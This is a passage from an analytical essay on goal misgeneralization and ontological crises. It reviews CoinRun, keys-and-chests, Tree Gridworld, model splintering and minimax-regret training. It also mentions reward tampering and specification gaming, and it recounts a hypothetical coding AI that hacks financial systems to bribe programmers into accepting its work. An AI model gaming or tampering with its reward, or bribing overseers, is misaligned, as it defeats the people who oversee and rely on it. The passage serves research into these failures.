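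Comparing the CoinRun agent with de Blanc's agent is complicated because de Blanc's agent acts on its utility function. The critic is the part of the CoinRun network that most resembles that function, but the CoinRun agent chooses its actions without using the critic. Anyone who claims that such a network has had an ontological crisis would need to specify whether the actor's goal, the critic's estimates or both had lost their meaning.

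### Whether the network had a concept of a coin

Hilton and colleagues examined a CoinRun agent two years before Langosco and colleagues published. They split the activity of one network layer into 16 components and looked at the pictures that activated each component most. One component seemed to respond to coins, and others to walls, saw blades and the edges of platforms. In ordinary levels, a visible coin raised the critic's estimate.

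When jbkjr and Langosco tested this published agent with the coins moved, it ignored them, as their own agent had. When they repeated the analysis of its components on the new pictures, the coins generally no longer raised the estimate, and no single component picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Some components responded to coins together with saw blades, and others to coins together with coloured ground.

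This apparent concept split came from changing the pictures used in the analysis, while the network's weights stayed the same. More likely, the network never had a concept of a coin separate from the coin's usual place. This fits one of Hilton and colleagues' observations, in which a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, raised the critic's estimate of success from 95% to 98% for a single step.

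The evidence is thin, and jbkjr and Langosco call their results somewhat inconclusive. In a reply on LessWrong, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised two problems with the analysis. First, the modified game was based on a later version of CoinRun that lacks the speed indicator in the published agent's training images, so the coin's position was not the only change. Second, jbkjr and Langosco had used the modified levels both to find the components and to measure their effect on the critic. Hilton suggested finding the components in ordinary levels and then measuring them in modified ones. A coin component might still exist but be less active when the coin moves, or it might be equally active but affect the critic less. Hilton thought both were probably true to some degree.

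If the network had no separate concept of a coin, its ontology differed from its designers' from the start. They rewarded it for reaching a coin, but it had learned something closer to "the coin and wall at the end". This mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization without being an ontological crisis, because the network never replaced one ontology with another.

Later interpretability work has not settled the matter. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five types of agent on CoinRun, but each trained on only 10 levels, for a million steps. Hilton and colleagues' agents did badly on new levels even after training on 100, so the 2025 agents probably provide little evidence about which goals carry over.

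### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that location could not serve as a proxy. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape.

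Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They first found that the original comparison was uneven, because shrinking the picture to the network's input size made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line.

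The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. Each picture reaches it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid alone. An agent that uses the red grid can't see a green line and goes to the yellow gem, while to one that uses the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from its training. The choice of grid is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between a green line and a red one accounted for only 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

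"It prefers colour to shape" is therefore a goal stated in human concepts. It correctly describes what most of the agents did with a red line and a yellow gem, but it is wrong for many of the same agents when the line is green. The result is still goal misgeneralization, but an observer who identifies a behavioural goal from a clear pattern of choices can be wrong about what the agent will do next, because the network does not sort objects the way the observer does.

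Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses or black diamonds in mazes, and shape generally affected the agents' later choices more than colour did. Together, the three experiments suggest that whether a network generalizes by colour or by shape depends on the details of the pictures and the training.

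Brown and Young also tested whether such preferences are consistent. They took 24 objects, many of which the agents had never encountered in training, and offered each agent all 276 possible pairs, running 100 mazes per pair. They gave every object a score and predicted the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So a network with no written utility function can choose roughly as if it had one, even among unfamiliar objects. However, the researchers assigned these scores to their own list of objects, and the scores are not part of the network.

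### An agent that generates both goals

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the CoinRun agent with concept extrapolation, a method Armstrong had described on AXRP. Their agent first trained with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved pictures from the first 50 steps of each. Their algorithm compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin.

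The agent could then show a person two pictures, each scoring highly under a different candidate reward, and ask which was correct. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps using its own version of that reward. A "prudent" variant asked nobody and pursued the average of the two candidate rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
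| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human answer | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human answer | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement, because their agent beat the script by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63. Their agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. They do not report how an agent trained with the true reward would do on the same levels, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remained. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result difficult for others to check.

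This is the best evidence from CoinRun that one remedy might work for both ontological crises and goal misgeneralization. Armstrong and colleagues connect the experiment to "model splintering", in which conditions change so much that concepts that were once valid no longer are. That description covers an ontological crisis as well as a moved coin, and Armstrong proposes the same remedy for both.

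But CoinRun tests only the easier half of this proposal. The agent received new pictures in which the coin and the right end of the level were visibly apart, so it could find the two candidates by comparing these pictures with old ones. If a network's concepts changed while its situations stayed the same, there might be no new pictures to compare. The pictures alone also could not determine which candidate was correct, so a person supplied that answer, as the programmers of the diamond-seeking agent might have to for carbon-14.

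### What follows for the reduction claim

CoinRun supports the reduction claim in one respect, because the network's outputs cannot become undefined the way de Blanc's utility function did. For any image, the actor returns a probability for each action and the critic returns a number. The experiment shows that these outputs can be unsuited to a new situation while the agent remains competent.

This argument rules out only a crisis in the strict sense. The variant of AIXI that believes only in classical atoms also has a utility function that is always defined, yet it pursues diamonds in a universe that does not exist. A network could have a similar problem if training changed its encoding. The actor would still return probabilities, but it would compute them from signals whose meanings had changed.

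The CoinRun agent's ontology stayed the same during testing. Its weights were fixed, so the network turned pictures into internal signals by the same rule before and after the researchers moved the coin. Almost the only thing that changed was the input. The experiment therefore shows that goal misgeneralization can occur without a change of ontology. The claim that ontological crises reduce to goal misgeneralization is about what happens when the ontology does change, so more cases like CoinRun would not help to establish it.

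Brown and Young's experiment comes closer to a test, because most of their agents were later trained on a second goal. Preferences from the first goal persisted, even for features that the second goal lacked. But Brown and Young measured the agents' choices, not their internal encodings, so the result does not show whether the preferences survived a change of concepts or the concepts stayed much the same.

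A defender of the reduction claim could reply that people often use networks with fixed weights, and that such a network cannot replace its ontology, so only goal misgeneralization would remain a concern. This is convincing for Langosco and colleagues' agent, which has no memory and so cannot register that the coin is behind it once the coin is out of view. It is less convincing for networks with memory, which can form a new picture of their situation while their weights stay the same. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent had a memory, but they examined only how much reward it earned.

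## Keys and chests: valuing the means, and what follows if one concept becomes two

The CoinRun agent ignored the coin because moving right had always led to it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on a task in which the proxy was a necessary step towards the reward. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and the key then appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the picture. Keys earn no reward by themselves, but if the agent reaches a chest while holding one, the chest opens, the agent earns a reward and the key disappears.

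The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent therefore needed only half the keys in a test maze, but it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally, it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory while a chest was still unopened. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Its average reward was much lower in the test mazes, but that comparison is hard to interpret unless the agent could open the same number of chests in both kinds of maze.

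Langosco and colleagues credit the design to a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. Barnett expected that an agent surrounded by chests would run into them while moving between keys, and so would never need to look for them. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce when the appetite evolved and are now plentiful. He also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents that did their tasks as efficiently as possible, one collecting keys and the other opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be better evidence of its goal than a low score.

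### Why the agent learned to collect keys

With k keys and c chests, an agent that has enough time can open min(k, c) chests. Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. A sixth key would let the agent open one more chest, but an eleventh chest would make no difference, so treating every key as valuable was correct in training. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, an extra chest would add one reward and an extra key would add nothing.

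Another reason, Langosco and colleagues suggest, is that keys are a denser goal than opened chests. The agent needs a key before it can open a chest, so an untrained agent that moves almost at random will pick up keys earlier than it opens chests, and at least as often. The researchers also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy reward. That work supports their explanation only by analogy, because their own agent never received a reward for picking up a key. The reward for opening a chest reinforced the key-collecting that came before it.

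The agent also loses little by collecting more keys than it needs. The training algorithm discounts a reward t steps away to 0.999ᵗ of its full value, so a 40-step detour to fetch useless keys reduces the value of the next chest by only about 4%. The loss becomes serious only if the agent runs out of time.

### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a simpler version of the experiment on a 13 by 13 grid. The ordinary training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. In both, the agent could open at most three chests, and the episode ended when it had opened three or after 128 steps. The agents could see the whole maze. A commenter on Barnett's proposal had predicted that this would make the best policy easier to learn, but many agents still collected too many keys.

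The researchers express the proxy goal as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. They never trained an agent on this reward. To detect whether an agent collected too many keys, they measured how many it carried on average, since it could never use more than three.

They compared several training methods. The standard one, domain randomization, draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture in which a proportion α have many keys. If α is 1%, an agent that fails completely in those mazes loses only about 1% of the available reward, and training may never correct the failure. The paper proves more generally that if α is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training allows, at least one policy that training could produce pursues the proxy goal. The proof does not show how likely training is to produce that policy.

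The alternative is to look for mazes in which the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than it could. For a policy π in a maze θ, the regret is:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Minimax-regret training tries to minimize the policy's highest regret. A policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward for any mixture of the mazes covered by training. Low reward would be a poor criterion for choosing training mazes, because some mazes have all their keys behind walls and no agent can earn anything there. Agents trained on low-reward mazes did not become competent in any maze. Minimax-regret training discards impossible mazes because their regret is zero.

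In practice, the most flexible method in the study, ACCEL, repeats four steps:

1. Draw new mazes from the ordinary mixture, let the current agent play them and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the mazes with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on mazes drawn from the store, and update their estimates.
4. Make 12 small random changes to those mazes, such as adding a wall or moving a key, and add the results to the store if their estimated regret is high enough.

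A simpler method, PLR⊥, leaves out the fourth step. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never altered the number of keys or chests, so it could make more mazes like a rare many-keys maze it had already found, but it could not turn an ordinary maze into one.

To calculate regret, the researchers also needed the best possible reward. The mazes were small enough to compute it exactly, by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and three chests. This would be impractical for larger tasks, so they also tried estimating it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that maze.

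| Training method | Result in the many-keys mazes |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Misgeneralizes until α is about 10% |
| ACCEL with the exact best reward | Robust at every α above zero that the researchers tried, down to 0.001% |
| ACCEL with the estimated best reward | Worse than domain randomization |

The estimate fails because an agent rarely opens many of the chests by chance when there are only three. Suppose a maze offers nearly 3 points, but the agent has never earned more than 1 there and now averages 0.9. Its true regret is about 2.1 but its estimated regret is 0.1, so the store discards the maze even though the agent could still improve a lot on it. This error hurt ACCEL more than PLR⊥.

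The main methods also had no many-keys mazes to draw on when α was zero, because the ordinary mixture contained none. The researchers then let ACCEL's changes switch a maze between few keys and many, and ACCEL filled its store with many-keys mazes. This worked because the designers had already made the number of keys something that could vary. The method also needs a reliable reward in the rare mazes, which the paper states as an assumption.

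### The same two concepts with the wrong weights

In the formula for the proxy goal, the value of keys approaches zero as η approaches 1, and the proxy goal becomes the intended one. Both goals use the concepts "key" and "chest" and differ only in how much each counts. The over-collecting agent could therefore have the right concepts but give keys and chests the wrong relative value. As in CoinRun, the network didn't change during testing, so its concepts didn't either.

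The keys in the inventory complicate this a little. The designers distinguish a key lying in the maze from a picture of one the agent already holds, but Langosco and colleagues' agent did not do so reliably. It had little reason to learn the difference during training, because chests were plentiful and it could soon use any key it held. The network's concept of a key may therefore have been broader than the designers' from the start, which would be a mismatch between the two concepts rather than a change in the network's. Similarly, the CoinRun network may never have had a separate concept of a coin.

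### If "key" became two concepts

To add the missing change, suppose half the keys are duds, which open nothing and differ from working keys only by a small notch. At first, the network has one internal signal for keys, and the policy steers towards anything that activates it. Another part of the network predicts the next picture and keeps learning after the rewards have stopped. It eventually learns that notched keys don't open chests, and the signal for "key" splits into one for working keys and one for duds. It is not obvious which of the new signals should take over the old one's role in steering the policy.

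The answer depends partly on when the duds appeared. Suppose they were there from the start, in mazes with plenty of chests. A working key is then worth one chest and a dud nothing, so an agent that cannot tell them apart should value each key at half a chest. Several sets of values for the new concepts have that average:

| What happens to the old attraction | Working key | Dud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
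| Both kinds inherit it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It follows the keys that open chests | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| It follows the duds | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent with a single signal for keys would act the same way under all three. Recordings of its training would favour the second row, because no chest ever opened for an agent that held only duds. But the network does not store those recordings, and the policy's weights only specify how to respond to the old signal. If both new signals feed into the policy as the old one did, the agent will continue to collect both kinds of key. If only one of them takes over the old connections, the agent will pursue only that kind, which may be the duds.

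Now suppose that every training key worked and the duds appeared only afterwards. In training, "things shaped like keys" and "things that open chests" were the same objects, so even complete recordings could not show which had attracted the agent. The intended goal is still clear, because the reward is for opening chests and duds open none, but the behavioural goal of collecting keys is not, because the agent learned to value a means of opening chests and some of the objects it values no longer open them.

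If the rewards resumed, training would gradually weaken any attraction to duds. The pressure might be slight, though, because at the same discount rate a ten-step detour reduces the value of later rewards by only about 1%.

### Armstrong's model splintering

Model splintering, the idea that Armstrong and colleagues applied to CoinRun, covers both the appearance of new duds and the discovery that some familiar keys never worked. Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}, where F is its set of features, E is the set of environments in which it is valid, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. A better model, M\*, has a map q that translates its descriptions back into those of the old model. The old reward R carries over to a new reward R\* if, for every new description e\* that q can translate:

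R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

The reward splinters if several equally natural versions of R\* at least approximately satisfy this condition but disagree about other situations. Armstrong admits that this definition relies on loose terms, including "simple" and "natural".

We can apply the condition to the agent's attraction to keys. If the duds were there from the start, q translates both working keys and duds as "key", and the exact condition gives both the old value (the first row of the table). This preserves the old goal, but the agent keeps collecting useless keys. If the duds came later, q translates only situations from training, where every key worked, so the condition fixes the value of working keys but not of duds. An attraction to the shape of a key, to whatever opens a chest, or to any weighted mixture of the two then satisfies the condition, so the goal splinters.

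Armstrong also recommends checking for splintering relative to the original training model, because checking only one step at a time can miss it. Suppose the agent first enters mazes with duds while it still notices only the shape of keys. Its goal of collecting key-shaped objects carries over naturally. Later it learns which keys work, and the goal again carries over naturally. But if the agent compares its final model directly with its model of the training mazes, it finds two natural versions of the goal.

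One commenter thought Armstrong had linked splintering too closely to input shift. The commenter described a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. It fails on a white cat, although the classifier's features have not changed. On this view, splintering can result from a system's own learning, unlike an input shift, which comes from outside the system.

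Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one problem might apply to the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention, because people can guard against an input shift by improving the agent's environment or detecting when it has changed, but might have to alter the learning system itself to prevent dangerous splits. The commenter agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent could do for itself.

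The commenter first thought the proposal was about crises inside the machine, but came to think that Armstrong was mainly interested in changes to people's own models of their values. If people decide that a moral word covers several different things, an agent trained on the old word has to find out and decide what to do. In the maze, the designers might decide that some chests should stay shut. The agent's goal would then no longer be what they wanted, even if its concepts and its mazes had not changed. Armstrong replied that he hoped to automate the handling of such situations, but he did not say whether he meant changes in the machine or in people. The difference matters for the reduction claim because an example of people revising their values is not evidence about what happens inside a network.

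The same commenter observed that most deep neural networks have a fixed set of features and learn only by changing their parameters, which makes it harder to describe them as having ontological crises. But a fixed set of features does not rule out the concept of a key splitting into two, because that split is a change in what the features encode.

### Two readings of the split key

A defender of the reduction claim would say that the split only exposes a mistake that was already there. The agent had learned to value keys more than the reward justified, and when "key" became two concepts, it competently kept collecting useless objects. This happened because training never separated a key's shape from its use, and the remedy is to include duds in the training mazes. Minimax-regret training could find the most useful of these mazes automatically, if the designers had allowed for duds.

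This reading is convincing if the duds appeared after training, because the agent has then met a new kind of object and its goal has generalized badly. The concept split may affect which keys it collects, but an agent that never noticed the notch would collect duds too.

Someone who regards a concept split as a separate failure from goal misgeneralization would point to the version in which the duds were there from the start. Suppose the agent used to collect both kinds of key, and after the split it collects only duds. It now opens no chests, although the mazes are the same. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not cover this case because the inputs have not shifted. Training on more varied mazes beforehand would not necessarily prevent the failure, since the agent had already met both kinds of key many times. To predict it, a researcher would need to know how the new signals connect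 to the policy.

The separatist reading is plausible, but it depends on the network in the thought experiment having learned to tell the keys apart after the rewards stopped. If it had learned this to earn more reward, the same training would probably have strengthened its attraction to working keys and weakened its attraction to duds. The keys-and-chests experiments cannot show how often a network's concepts would split without this correction, because both experiments tested networks that had stopped learning.

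## Tree Gridworld: an agent that never stops learning

Unlike the keys-and-chests agents, one agent that Shah and colleagues studied never stopped learning. It acted in Tree Gridworld, a simulated forest on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with 10 trees. The agent can see the whole grid. Chopping down a tree removes it and earns the agent 1 point.

New trees appear at random on empty squares. If n trees are standing, and n is less than the maximum of 10, the chance of a new tree at each step is:

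r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |

Leaving one tree standing therefore makes a new tree about 87,000 times more likely than clearing the grid does. The best long-term policy is to chop freely when there are many trees and hold back when there are few. Nobody resets the grid if the agent gets this wrong. For efficiency, the agent ran in 256 copies of the grid at once and learned from all of them.

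At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grids usually had 10 trees. As it became better at chopping, its reward rose to a peak. But it kept chopping when only a few trees were left, and most grids lost all their trees. Reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end of the run, the grids usually had 6 to 9 trees. The published graph shows one randomly chosen run, but Shah and colleagues report the same pattern with other random seeds.

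To measure how eagerly the agent chopped, they ran its policy from various points in training for 200 steps in grids where every felled tree was immediately replaced, which kept the number of trees constant. They scored each policy's "affinity" for trees on a scale where 0 means it collected as much reward as a random policy and 1 means it collected as much as a policy that always goes for trees. Around the time of the collapse, affinity was well above zero even in grids with one to three trees. The final policy's affinity was near zero with up to six trees and much higher with seven or more.

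### Every moment as a test

Goal misgeneralization normally requires a split between training and testing, which Tree Gridworld lacks. Shah and colleagues therefore count everything the agent experiences up to its first peak in reward as training, and everything after that as the test. Before the peak, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. Its experience therefore fitted a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible, and what it had learned was too close to the fast end. The agent then created the new situation itself by becoming skilled enough to make trees scarce, whereas in CoinRun the researchers created it by moving the coin.

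This matters for the reduction claim because an agent that replaces its ontology must still be learning. If researchers can treat any moment as the end of training, every failure of such an agent comes after some training and looks like a failure to generalize from it. Shah and colleagues also don't strictly require the situations to change. They say a change makes misgeneralization more likely, and they mainly consider cases with one.

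The deforestation itself was probably not an ontological crisis. The affinity tests used saved policies, and the policy from around the collapse would probably have cleared a grid even if learning had stopped there, so a change of concepts is not needed to explain the failure. The agent's concepts may have changed during the recovery, when it came to treat six trees differently from seven, but the experiment measured only behaviour. If the agent did acquire a concept of scarcity, the concept improved its behaviour, as people who expect goals to adjust along with concepts would predict.

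However, the recovery depended on the one-in-a-million chance of regrowth. If all 256 grids were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, which would give the agent something to learn from. When Shah and colleagues set the chance to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay on how to classify such failures, argues that corrective feedback after deployment helps if an agent's goals change easily in response to it. But even very good feedback may come too late if a few actions can cause a catastrophe, as cutting down the last tree does when nothing can grow back.

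### The full definition

Shah and colleagues build their definition from two ideas. A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's prompt or training the system on a little more data. The system's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. A goal that fits its behaviour in the training setting is a training goal, and one that fits in the test setting is a test goal. A system can have several of each.

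Goal misgeneralization occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

1. The system has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

None of this requires an internal goal. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and hope someone will find a better one.

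In their simplest example, an assistant that is not a neural network books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features: the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. It looks for weights that explain Alice's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes all three features. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also explain her past choices, and an assistant with those weights will book expensive night flights. This is goal misgeneralization, since changing the weights would correct it. By contrast, the assistant is incapable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would require a feature it does not have.

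It is less clear whether the agent in Tree Gridworld was capable of chopping sustainably at the time of the collapse. It learned to do so only after a long time, and the definition requires that an agent can be tuned to the behavior quickly. The delay may have been due to the lack of trees to learn from. The agent might have learned much faster if it had been moved to fresh forests and penalized for felling the last few trees.

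*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested for capability in a different way. It also measured its agents' performance in mazes where the proxy goal and the intended goal agree, to rule out general incompetence as the cause of low scores elsewhere. It concluded that the agents could still pursue the proxy goal. That is evidence for the third condition, but it doesn't show that a little tuning would have made the agents pursue the intended goal.

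### Crises that fall outside the definition

If every ontological crisis met these three conditions, the reduction claim would be true by definition and experiments would be irrelevant. We can check this against Armstrong's 2011 list of what could happen to an AI's utility function in a crisis. He had in mind an AI with an explicit utility function, but the conditions concern behaviour, so they apply to his cases too. The last column below is an addition to his list.

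| Result of the crisis | Danger, according to Armstrong | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | None | No |
| Its utility function is scrambled and it cannot influence the result | Low | Depends on what counts as a goal |
| Its utility function is scrambled but it can influence the result | Very high | Yes |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | Maximal | Yes |
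| Its utility function resembles the old one with a little noise | High | Usually |

An AI that can no longer understand the world has lost its competence, so it fails the first condition. Armstrong thought this loss of understanding very unlikely, because the AI's own observations and deductions would probably have caused the crisis, and it would not adopt a model it could not use.

A partial loss of competence is harder to classify. Suppose an update to Alice's assistant removes its feature for night flights. It would competently book cheap, direct flights at three in the morning. It would seem to be pursuing the wrong goal, but if no quick tuning could restore the feature, Shah and colleagues would have to call this a capability failure. Goals and capabilities can also be hard to separate inside an agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025)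 accepts the distinction as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but points out that an agent needs capabilities to evaluate a possible target, because it has to understand whether and how it could get there. An agent whose new concepts made it misjudge this would choose bad targets through incompetence.

The second row of the table concerns an AI that understands the world but cannot affect how much utility it gets. In Armstrong's example, the AI's utility function comes to depend on tiny details of a chaotic system, which the AI cannot control. He expected such an AI to do nothing. Some commenters disagreed. One thought it might gather resources to find out whether it could have some influence. Another suggested that a subsystem, such as the AI's memory manager, might take over once the main goal no longer guided the AI's actions. In either case, the AI would be competently pursuing something,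 so the failure would be closer to goal misgeneralization than Armstrong supposed.

Even if the AI did nothing, one could argue that its behaviour was consistent with a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticizes a measure that attributes a goal to a system if assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well. The paper gives the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. By this reasoning, an AI that does nothing is perfectly pursuing any goal that it cannot influence, and the third condition excludes nothing. Shah and colleagues avoid this when choosing examples by looking for a "non-trivial" task that the system does almost perfectly, but their definition does not include that requirement.

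A crisis can also end well, with the goal surviving in the new concepts. De Blanc's corridor agent still goes to the right-hand end, so there is no failure to describe. But an agent can also keep a goal that its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes code for human programmers and whose goal is to get them to click "merge", the button that accepts its work. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. After reading widely on the internet, the AI understands much more about the world and its own place in it, and it hacks into financial systems to steal money for bribes. This is goal misgeneralization without a crisis, because the AI's goal stayed the same and well defined while its world model changed greatly.

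The agent whose concept of a key split into two poses a more serious difficulty for the reduction claim. It had always collected both working keys and duds, but after the split it collected only duds, in the same mazes. Although the agent could meet all three conditions, which concern only the test setting, it does not fit Shah and colleagues' description of misgeneralization, in which a single set of weights does well on the training data and badly later. The weights from before the split do well in both the old and new mazes, and the weights from after it do badly in both.

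A defender of the reduction claim could answer that an agent that never stops learning consists of its weights and the algorithm that updates them. That system did well for a while and then badly, which could be called poor generalization. This is a reasonable way to describe a lifelong learner, but it makes "generalization" cover anything that learning might do to a network, including damaging a goal that had been generalizing correctly.

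### When the intended goal gives no verdict

The second condition assumes there is a fact about whether the agent's behaviour achieves the intended goal, but in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation there may not be one.

Suppose willows appear in Tree Gridworld. When the agent cuts a willow, the stump stays in place and grows back, so it is unclear whether the agent has chopped down a tree. The reward program could give a point whenever a tree disappears from its square, or whenever the agent cuts a tree. The two versions always gave the same reward in the original game because cutting a tree always removed it. Now an agent that spends all its time cutting willows earns nothing under the first version and a great deal under the second, so its behaviour is goal misgeneralization only under the first.

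The obvious reply is that the researchers wrote only one of these programs. A reward computed from observations always returns a number, and therefore a verdict, which is all the definition needs. This reply is correct but incomplete. The loss of atoms left de Blanc's utility function undefined, but no change in the physics can do that to a reward computed from observations.

But the verdict may not reflect what the designers meant, since they might have chosen one program over the other because it was a line shorter. Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, which the designers want, the design objective, which they write down, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. They define goal misgeneralization as a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives. A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives is specification gaming, in which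 a system exploits a badly written score. If the designers would clearly want the agent to cut willows but their program gives no points for it, the mistake is in the program. If they have never thought about willows and their wishes do not settle the question, neither term identifies a mistake. One can still say that the agent misgeneralized relative to the program, but that depends on an arbitrary choice of code.

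*Outer vs inner misalignment* raises a problem for the usual behavioural definition, which requires evaluating the original reward in the new environment. That is easy if the environments are similar, as when a system that learned Go against an AI plays a human. But if they are very different, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, which blurs the line between a badly specified reward and a misgeneralized goal. In the story of the AI that bribes programmers, someone could interpret the original reward as "programmers click merge", in which case the AI achieves it perfectly.

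Researchers also disagree about how to classify reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, while *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts it in a separate category. Part of the difficulty is that the agent scores very high under the altered reward program but may score very low under the original.

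The philosopher Saul Kripke described a similar problem about following rules. However many sums a person has done, more than one rule fits all the answers, and these rules give different answers to sums the person has not yet done. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) argues that a model's objective function does not solve Kripke's problem, even if it applies to any new case. In Kripke's view, a way of continuing is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. A speaker is part of such a practice, but a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments.

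An agent that never stops learning could be in a better position than a model evaluated on a benchmark. If its designers are still watching when the first willow appears, they can decide what they want and change the reward, which would give the agent a standard that did not exist before. Until they decide, anyone who calls the agent's goal wrong is assuming an answer that nobody has given.

### Later versions of the definition

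Some recent definitions are looser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that goal misgeneralization occurs if a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but produces undesired outputs in new situations. This definition doesn't require the system to be capable of the intended task, and it defines failure by what people want instead of by a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model that draws "incorrect general lessons" from its training data. Read literally, that phrase could include capability failures, such as the sphere-visiting agent that got stuck. Definitions this broad make the reduction claim easy to defend, but the claim then means little more than that something went wrong after training.

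Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a stricter definition of goal misgeneralization. They represent the world as a set of variables, with arrows showing which influence which, along with the agent's decisions and a utility function, U, that represents the training objective. A training environment is ambiguous between U and another utility function, Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions. An agent misgeneralizes if its policies are optimal for U in training but, under new conditions, are optimal for Ũ and very poor for U. They prove that if training could produce any of the agents that are optimal in an ambiguous environment, and Ũ differs enough from U elsewhere, then it could produce one that misgeneralizes.

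This version classifies some of the earlier cases differently. The agent in Tree Gridworld would not qualify, because it was still learning to chop and was far from optimal when its reward first peaked. Alice's assistant might qualify after losing its feature for night flights, because Friedl and colleagues require competence only at the goal the agent pursues under the new conditions.

However, they also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the world itself. They acknowledge this as a limitation that excludes what they call "ontology mismatch", and suggest that future work could relax the assumption. The assumption guarantees that U has a value in every situation they consider, so the problem of the willows cannot arise. It also means their proof is not evidence for or against the reduction claim, since an ontological crisis involves a change in the variables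 themselves.

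## Networks whose internal representations change while their inputs do not

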